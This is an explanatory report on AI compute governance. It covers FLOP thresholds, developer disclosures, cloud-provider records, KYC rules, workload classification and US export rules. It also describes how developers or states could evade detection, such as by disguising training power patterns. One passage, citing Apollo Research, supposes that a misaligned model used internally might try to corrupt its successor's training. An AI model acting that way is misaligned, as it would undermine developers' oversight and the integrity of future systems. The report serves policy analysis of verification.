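# What quick AI compute measures miss and what hardware-based verification would add

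## What compute measures try to see

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. Governments that want to know who is building the most capable AI systems have made compute their main measure, because a developer can keep code on a laptop but needs thousands of specialized chips to train a leading model. This approach is called compute governance. It includes requirements to report large training runs, checks on customers who rent chips, export controls, and proposed treaties that would limit how much compute anyone may use. All of these depend on finding out how much compute a developer has and what the developer does with it.

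Quick measures of AI compute work today, with existing chips and without a treaty. Developers can disclose their own training, cloud providers can report on large customers, and analysts can look for data centers in satellite images, power records and building permits. Hardware-based verification uses the chips themselves, or devices attached to them, so that a regulator or a rival state does not have to take an operator's word. It could provide information that the quick measures miss, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of it.

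### Why regulators look at chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In training, computers repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but models run inference a great many times. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that inference takes up most AI compute, and cited an estimate of 90% from Amazon's cloud business. A building full of AI chips may therefore not be used for training at all.

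The same paper gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Large clusters are detectable because tens of thousands of chips draw dozens of megawatts and fill halls the size of football fields. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This last advantage may not be permanent because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, countries could eventually start producing their own chips.

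Compute measures are useful because compute has a good deal to do with what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its error on the training task. Developers acted on these findings by training with more compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. This was far faster than chips became cheaper, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

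### FLOP and thresholds

Compute measures count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second, and people often confuse the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's older A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

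A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or a treaty limit applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would make training illegal above a set level, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

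Sources disagree about which compute should count toward the total. After the main training run, called pretraining, developers improve a model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The recitals of the EU Act include this later compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, arguing that it usually came to about 1% of pretraining compute (14% in the largest case they knew of) and that outside companies often do the fine-tuning. But they also cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

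### A run of 10^26 FLOP

A compute threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips running for a length of time. One example is a run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, a chip so common in this literature that authors express other hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or nearly 8,000 years on a single chip.

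For power, Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for an Nvidia server with eight chips, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip before storage, cooling and the network between servers. Koopmanschap and Barten work with a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt. The developer can spend the 2.9 million chip-days in many ways:

| H100 chips | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 965 | 3 to 4 MW |
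| 10,000 | 290 | 10 to 13 MW |
| 30,000 | 96 | 30 to 38 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 | 100 to 130 MW |

Total electricity use is about the same in every row, some 70 to 90 gigawatt-hours. The load at any one moment varies, and it determines how large a grid connection and cooling plant the site needs, which an outsider might notice. Spreading the work over a longer run on fewer chips therefore makes it easier to hide. A company in a commercial race would be unlikely to accept a run of two and a half years on 3,000 chips, because its model would be out of date by the time it was finished, but a government that cared more about secrecy than speed might.

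Newer chips are faster, so the same work takes fewer of them. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic also roughly doubles the speed of a chip of the H100's generation, which halves the chip-days without changing the FLOP count. The size of the building needed to reach a given FLOP threshold is therefore not fixed, and it shrinks every year.

### Four questions for a complete regime

Once a rule exists, somebody has to check whether developers and states obey it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from declarations, in which owners of large amounts of compute report what they own and how they use it to the body that checks compliance. In the paper, "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The paper then splits the checking into four questions.

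- Accuracy: did the declared training or inference happen as the operator described it?
- Compliance: if the description is true, does the activity obey the rule? An operator might honestly declare a training set that contains forbidden biological data and hope that nobody looks closely.
- Undeclared uses: do the declared sites also do large-scale work that the operator has left out?
- Undeclared sites: do large clusters, or large scattered collections of chips, exist that nobody has reported?

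The list is exhaustive because if every declared use is true and lawful, and neither kind of site has undeclared uses, no large violation is left. It also shows where a violator would cheat. If a regime would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, anyone planning a violation would build a hidden cluster, and the regime would work about 30% of the time. Baker and colleagues note that a violator could combine a little unreported work at a declared site with a small undeclared site, each below the limit. They suggest setting the limit for each separate check at, say, half of the overall limit.

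The table compares the main measures on these questions. It shows the hardware-based checks working as their designers intend, which is an optimistic assumption at present.

| Measure | Accuracy | Compliance | Undeclared uses | Undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' disclosures | supply the claim | supply the claim | no | no |
| Cloud providers' records | partly, for rented chips | no | partly, for rented chips | no |
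| Outside observation of sites | no | no | faint hints | partly, for large sites |
| Chip registry and location checks | no | no | no | yes, for registered chips |
| On-chip mechanisms | yes | yes | yes | only if chips refuse unapproved work |
| Off-chip verification | yes | yes, with trusted test machines | yes | only if locked servers refuse unapproved work |
| Inspection | supporting | supporting | supporting | partly, once a site is under suspicion |

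A disclosure is the claim being checked, so it cannot settle any of the four questions alone. Cloud records are better because they come from a second party with its own meters and invoices. They can show that a customer's account of a run does not match the chip-hours billed. Providers can go further with workload classification, which uses power draw, network traffic and chip usage to infer whether a machine is training a model or running one. Baker and colleagues consider this a supplement because it is too coarse to answer any of the questions in full. They also class satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters as supplements. An operator can try to hide a data center by building it underground or inside another kind of factory, but each contractor who helps adds to the risk that someone will reveal it.

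Hardware-based checks are strongest inside known sites, which is where the quick measures are weakest. A chip could sign a record of the work it has done (a form of attestation), and chip metering would count its operations. Network recorders and power meters could do a similar job from outside the chip. But a recorder only works where someone has installed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for logging all traffic in and out of a cluster, addresses accuracy and undeclared uses but explicitly excludes undeclared compute.

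Finding undeclared sites therefore depends mostly on searches and on chip registries, which track each chip from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first question verifiers can no longer answer as the compute needed for a violation falls, because smaller sites are harder to find, while a monitor on each known chip works as well for a small cluster as for a large one. Human sources are the only group of methods that can help answer all four questions without new technology. Arms control has long used whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. How well they would work here depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal those people are.

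### Three failures that look alike

When a powerful model appears that no regulator knew about, compute monitoring may have failed in any of three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

A developer may have had no duty to report. Executive Order 14110, for example, covered training runs and the possession of large clusters, which it defined as more than 10^20 operations per second of capacity in a single data center with fast networking. At 10^15 per chip, that is 100,000 H100s. A company with 30,000 of them could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months without owning a reportable cluster. It would have had to report only if the run itself exceeded the threshold for training runs. This is a coverage gap, a kind of AI development that a measure would not detect even if everyone bound by it complied. Closing the gap requires changing the law, since better instruments would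 not help. Disclosure laws differ a good deal in whom they bind.

A developer may also have had a duty and broken it without being detected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on compute figures from the developers themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that a figure was right or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Fines and whistleblowers may still keep most companies honest, but they are a weak basis for trust between rival states. Baker's four questions, and hardware-based verification generally, are meant to deal with these undetected breaches.

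The third possibility is that the developer reported truthfully but the regulator learned little about the model from the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) advocates thresholds but calls compute an indirect proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Recent evidence suggests that this filter now misses more of the models that deserve a closer look. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The disclosure does not cover every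 model, and Anthropic's strongest may well have used more. Still, a regulator with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have been notified of several of the year's most capable systems, even if every developer had reported honestly.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25, and McCandlish wants regulators to look at models' actual capabilities as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, however, projects that any fixed threshold will cover a growing number of models, so an overseer must either handle the increase or raise the threshold. Lowering it also makes a breach easier to hide, because at 10^25 FLOP every figure in the worked example shrinks by a factor of ten, and 1,000 H100s drawing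 little more than a megawatt could finish the run in 290 days.

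## What developers disclose about their own training

Developers check whether a training run crosses a compute threshold by calculating its compute from either the model's design or the chips they used. The two calculations should give roughly the same answer.

### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

Training compute can be estimated from a model's design by counting the operations performed for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^26 FLOP to train. Many recent models use only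 a small part of their parameters for any one token, and N then counts only that part. An outsider who knows only the advertised size of such a model could overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and their utilization, which is the share of that speed they reach. The earlier example of 30,000 H100s running for 96 days, or about 69 million chip-hours, used 40% utilization. At 30% the total falls to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it rises to 1.2 × 10^26, so the same chip-hours can give a total above or below a 10^26 threshold. The developer can measure utilization during the run, but an outsider has to guess it.

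Neither method settles the dispute over which compute should count, so two honest developers could report rather different totals for the same work. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers, and each token in them takes about two operations per parameter instead of six. Developers also use compute for abandoned runs, small experiments, and generating training text with other models. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, generating this synthetic data counts, but a developer still has to decide which data belongs to which model.

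Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if they know its size and how much data it was trained on. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these together and then by six gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, within 1% of the total in the paper. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for a return to that level of openness about architecture, training method and data. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 public claims by 12 model makers about matters such as performance and safety, and could directly verify only 21% from what the companies released with them. A FLOP total is also hard to check when the company doesn't disclose the model's size, data or chip-hours.

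Financial filings offer another comparison, and companies have strong legal reasons not to mislead investors in them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. But the total is too coarse to show whether the company left out a training run. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an assumed round price, the 69 million chip-hours in the example cost about $140 million, and Anthropic's research and development spending would pay for over 30 such runs.

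### What the European and Californian duties reach

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

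California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead uses its threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers. Covered developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But SB 53 does not require anyone to file a FLOP total. A developer works out its own total and files nothing if it concludes that it is below the threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the chip rental in the example.

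Ansari's review found no independent check of such figures. It dates from April 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules, and does not cover SB 53, but its conclusion probably holds for both laws today. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate models, which may expose a careless false figure. However, the developer supplies the documents, and tests of a finished model measure its abilities, from which nobody can reliably calculate the FLOP used in training. SB 53 does not provide for any measurement of training compute. Cloud providers' records can serve as a cross-check where the developer rented its chips. Researchers are also working on technical proof that a declared training run happened as described.

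The United States has some experience with this kind of reporting. Ansari considers the revoked Executive Order 14110 a useful precedent because it showed that a government can administer reporting rules based on compute. The order never tested whether the reports would have been accurate and complete if a company had tried to cheat.

### What only the developer can add up

Despite these weaknesses, a truthful disclosure covers more than any other quick measure. Suppose a developer does 30 million of the 69 million chip-hours in its own building and rents the rest equally from three cloud providers. Each provider supplies less than a fifth of the run and cannot see the work done in the developer's building. An analyst with satellite images may find all four sites but cannot tell that all four were training the same model. The developer knows the total because its engineers scheduled the jobs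 and combined the results.

The developer also knows what the chips were doing. Generating text for customers and generating text for the next model's training look much alike from outside, but the developer's records show them as different jobs with different owners. A developer can also report a run before it starts, while every other quick measure depends on a building, a bill or an electrical load that already exists.

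### Developers, runs and models that go unreported

Disclosure works best for the few well-known developers about whom regulators already know the most. A regulator can demand a late report from a company it knows about, but it has no reason to contact one it has never heard of or believes to be far below the threshold. A laboratory in a country without a disclosure law may have nothing to file.

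Known developers can also file reports that are accurate but incomplete, for example by reporting one training run and omitting another. Ansari mentions other ways compute can go uncounted, including fine-tuning, splitting training across reporting boundaries, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some of this may be legal, depending on how a law defines the total. A regulator who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether compute was lawfully excluded or concealed.

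Disclosure rules apply less clearly to models that a company keeps for its own use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer can argue that the Act imposes no duty on it for an internal model. SB 53 goes a little further. It requires a public report when a developer releases a model, but the largest developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

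This matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company knows about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests AI models for such behavior, wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Several recent proposals would give compute auditors a similar position.

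### Accounting for all of a company's compute

A list of training runs doesn't show whether any are missing, but an omitted run would leave a gap if the developer had to account for every hour of every chip. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. The proposal is meant to support "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI. Lifland argues that limiting training runs would not be enough on its own, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and progress could jump once a run was approved.

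Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how such a disclosure could be made. A company would first log all its computing work, with the chip type, the chip-hours and the time window for each job. Other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Person or account in the log | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | owner of the job | code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job; other jobs and agents that it started |
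| Serving customers | customer's access key or login | model; tokens; transcript, if the company may keep it; whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | access key | model; tokens; transcript, if the company may keep it; research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | owner of the job | model; tokens; transcript, if the company may keep it; the work under observation |

The links between jobs matter because an employee's request to an internal model may start an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own), and the agent may then start a series of training experiments. Without the links, an auditor might mistake the request for ordinary office work.

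The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify the jobs using both AI and people. "Capabilities" compute includes anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and many edge cases. Their illustrative company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 2% on customer traffic that it later uses for training, for a total of 66%. Serving other customers takes 19%, safeguards against misuse 4% and other research 4%. The remaining 7% is idle because of spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.

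About every two weeks, the company would publish these shares, its method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities group, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A mislabeled project that used 10% of that group's compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing in a sample of 30. A project that used 1% would have a 26% chance, but if it continued for a year, it would almost certainly appear in at least one report. A reader would still have to recognize from the description that the label was wrong.

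Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosure into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move it to financial reports or a new regulation with real liability. They expect executives to check their own records more carefully if a false report could get them into trouble. That would help catch honest mistakes and work that employees hide from management, but it would do less about executives who intend to deceive.

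### What the auditors would have to establish

Lifland divides the audit into two tasks: confirming that the company uses the compute visible to auditors as it claims, and confirming that there is no other compute. The second task is partly arithmetic. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its log accounts for only 30 million, the auditor has to find out whether the other 3.6 million were really idle. This only works if the auditor knows how many chips the company has, including any it uses through other firms, and the log alone cannot establish that number.

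For the first task, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes giving auditors extensive access, like that of privileged employees. It suggests that interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. To avoid having to tell safety research from capabilities research, it would require companies to publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research under that label would then be funding research that helps its competitors. The drawback is that researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods in safety work, for fear of leaking them.

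The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify today or in the near future. Dean and Larsen are more cautious, conceding that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to evade it. A company might classify capabilities work as something else or have an outside firm do it. They estimate that with additional auditing measures, the error could stay at about 6% even under such pressure. That estimate is for a proposed system, and in the blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) express little confidence in any given detail.

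Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean model a slowdown in which capabilities research gets at most 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of the total, the true share could be 21%, which is still far below the 66% in the illustration and would still be a large slowdown. The error matters more for a limit on individual training runs. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that verifying total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, is not enough to rule out covert development.

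## What cloud providers can report

An outsider cannot tell from a company's log of its own computing work whether anything is missing. When the company rents its chips, the cloud provider keeps a second set of records, because it has to measure what each customer uses to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that governments use these records to check on AI developers, much as they use banks to look for money laundering. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer who breaks the rules, whereas a chip seller cannot take back chips it has sold.

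### What providers know about their customers

Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data, and some sell services designed to make this impossible. But providers know a good deal about how customers use the chips. The table summarizes what Heim and colleagues learned from providers' privacy policies and six interviews.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Do providers already have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
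|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | who the customer is | yes | much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | compute available to the customer | yes, for billing | hardly |
| Power draw, network traffic between servers | kind of work, compute used | usually | partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | kind of work, compute used | some do | partly, at a cost in efficiency |
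| Code, training data, model settings | exactly what the customer is training | no | not applicable |

The network layout is especially informative because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections, which few other customers need. Servers with no way to exchange data cannot be working on the same run. Providers also meter the traffic in and out of a cluster. Heavy traffic might mean that the customer is serving users, or that chips in another building are taking part in the run.

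Payment details identify an account, but the account may belong to a shell company. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the provider to find out who owns or controls that company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts a checklist from banking. The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also record the names, nationalities and home addresses of the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries and sanctions lists, then ask what the compute is for and whether the customer sublets any of it. Warning signs include unclear funding, large data flows to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading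 models usually need.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A provider can estimate a customer's compute with the same chip-based method that developers use, and its billing system already records the number of chips and the hours. At 40% utilization, a customer with 10,000 H100s could pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 29 days and reach 10^26 FLOP after 290 days.

Egan and Heim want providers to keep a running total and begin the identity checks before a customer reaches the threshold. A provider that set an alert at half of 10^26 FLOP would flag this customer on day 145. If the customer then rented another 20,000 chips, the remaining half would take only 48 days, so a large new order should also prompt a check.

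Utilization is harder to know. A provider that has not measured it can assume that every chip ran at full speed, which gives an upper limit on the computation performed. In 16-bit arithmetic, 3,000 H100s would perform at most 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a customer renting them for that long could not have completed a run of 10^26. In 8-bit arithmetic the limit doubles, so the customer could have. The provider therefore has to assume the fastest arithmetic that the chip supports, and will flag some customers who are far below the threshold.

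Direct measurements narrow the range. Counters on a chip record how many instructions it has carried out. Data traffic to and from the chip's memory and power draw also help, although power draw does not rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which they control all the software. The provider may then be unable to read the counters, but it still controls the network.

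Assumptions can change the estimate considerably. Heim and colleagues illustrate a run of 10^26 operations with about 60,000 H100s working for 90 days at 34% utilization. Those figures give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26.

Even an accurate total doesn't show how much compute a customer used to train any one model. A customer who used 10^26 FLOP may have trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones, or only served users. Providers should also track how fast a customer uses compute, because a customer who splits a training run among several providers may stay below the threshold at each.

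### Telling training from other work

The simplest way to classify a workload is by the order alone. A customer who rents tens of thousands of connected chips for three months is probably training a large model. Better methods use measurements. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, send data between servers in recognizable patterns and exchange little data with the internet. They suggested that providers measure sample jobs on each type of cluster they rent out, ask customers what they plan to run, and investigate when the measurements do not match the answer.

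They also cited an accuracy of 95% from research on the MIT Supercloud dataset. This result is weaker than it sounds. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran 3,430 jobs on a research cluster with 448 graphics chips and labeled each job with the neural network it was training. The networks came from ten families, such as U-Net for images and BERT for language. A classifier had to name the network from about a minute of a chip's readings, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. The best of the team's early methods was right 93% of the time, and later work reached 95%.

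All of these jobs were AI training, so the classifiers were not tested on distinguishing training from inference or from a weather simulation. Ansari describes the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training, but it is not the share of hidden training runs that a provider would catch.

The dataset also includes no attempts to evade detection. The team ran well-known neural networks on one kind of chip. A customer evading a rule could use unusual number formats, add misleading network traffic or deliberately run the chips inefficiently. These tricks cost money, but a customer who badly wanted to avoid detection might pay.

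An error rate of 5% would also be a problem with honest customers. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs that the customers should have reported. A classifier that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of job would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 49 of the other 980. Nearly three-quarters of the resulting reports to the regulator would be false alarms. Customer declarations and follow-up questions could rule out many of them, but would mean more work for the provider.

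In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic tests of classification against deliberate evasion. Several have appeared since, including *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which uses readings from the chips themselves. Power measurements are more directly useful to a provider because it can meter its own building without relying on the customer's software.

In most large training runs, the chips all repeatedly compute and then exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They then tried eight ways to hide training, and the only one that worked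 was making the amount of work vary greatly from round to round. The strongest form of this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs.

In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same increase applied to the 69 million chip-hours of the earlier example, the developer would need between 133 million and 253 million. That would be a serious deterrent for a company, though less so for a state. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on the messier power draw of a real data center with many customers at once.

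*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used real hardware, but only one chip. A classifier used the power draw of an Nvidia H200 to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. The experimenters also disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a detector that had not been trained on it. The detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises. The probe that measured power took ten million readings a second, far more than an ordinary power meter.

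### US rules on cloud providers

US policy has moved away from reports on large training runs and toward control over which companies may rent chips. Executive Order 14110 required reports on the existence and location of clusters above 10^20 operations per second, but only if their networking was faster than 100 gigabits per second. It also told the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers report foreign customers who used their services to train models with more than 10^26 operations.

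The department proposed a KYC rule in January 2024 to carry out the second clause. It would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to report large training runs by those customers. It did not cover American customers, who were supposed to report their own runs. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not formally end the proposal, part of which rests on an older order about cyberattacks, but the rule's prospects have been unclear since.

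Export controls left a different gap. The department said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department control remote access much as it controls shipments. In June, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Neither bill had closed the gap by November, when the department acted through its own regulations.

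The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places also counts. Exporters and data centers must look into who owns their customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores, are exempt.

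"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule counts linked data centers together, and it also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already had such customers before publication have 90 days to get a license.

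The rule therefore reaches much smaller customers than the executive order did, but for a different purpose. Whether it applies depends on where a customer is based and how much capacity it can use, not on what it trains, so an American or French company could train a very large model on rented chips without triggering it. The rule also concerns exports and overseas data centers, so it appears not to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. As of December 2026, the rule does not help a regulator compare an American developer's FLOP figure with its provider's records.

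### Customers and chips outside the records

Even a strict KYC rule identifies only the account holder, who may not be the one using the chips. If a provider rents 10,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them on to ten companies, the provider has one customer on record and may know nothing about the ten companies. Conversely, one developer can set up ten companies that each rent 1,000 chips. Providers already look for customers with several accounts, because some people open new ones to get around the terms of service. But a well-funded developer with good lawyers will be harder to spot than someone abusing a free trial. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

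Foreign providers are a further problem for any one government. The November rule covers some of them because it applies to American chips abroad, but it depends on what a company knows about its customers, and some companies will prefer not to ask. A foreign provider using chips made outside the reach of US law has no such duty. Clusters that nobody rents out leave no cloud records.

Cloud records are also less independent when the provider has a stake in the developer's success. Google trains its own models in its own data centers, so it would be reporting on itself. Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that in these cases both companies gain from fast progress and have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report. They recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower programs and possibly licenses for the providers. These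 measures would help, but they would mean regulating the cloud company as well as the developer, and cloud reporting was appealing partly because the government would not have to set up much new oversight.

The history of banking suggests that cloud providers will not report unless they are forced to. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. According to Egan and Heim, reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, splitting large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

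### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers often run confidential work, and a provider that builds its own AI models might learn something useful about a competitor. Egan and Heim expected industry to react strongly to any rule that seriously affected privacy, citing Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI. But they argued that a FLOP estimate requires only billing data, which the provider already has.

This answer works well for identity checks and compute totals, but less well for workload classification. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed readings from individual servers could expose something about a customer's data. They would let the provider keep the details and notify the government only if the provider had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers better than sending everything to a regulator, but it leaves the initial decision about whether to report a customer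 to a company that wants to keep that customer's business.

Reporting on foreign customers is more sensitive. Europe's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues propose that providers instead report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which could then share some of the information.

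Another objection to KYC rules is their cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They argue that banks have to check millions of people, while a compute rule with a high threshold would affect only a few customers of a few very large companies. They suggest starting at about the compute used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The cost objection applies much more strongly to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which covered all foreign cloud customers, most of whom will never train a large model.

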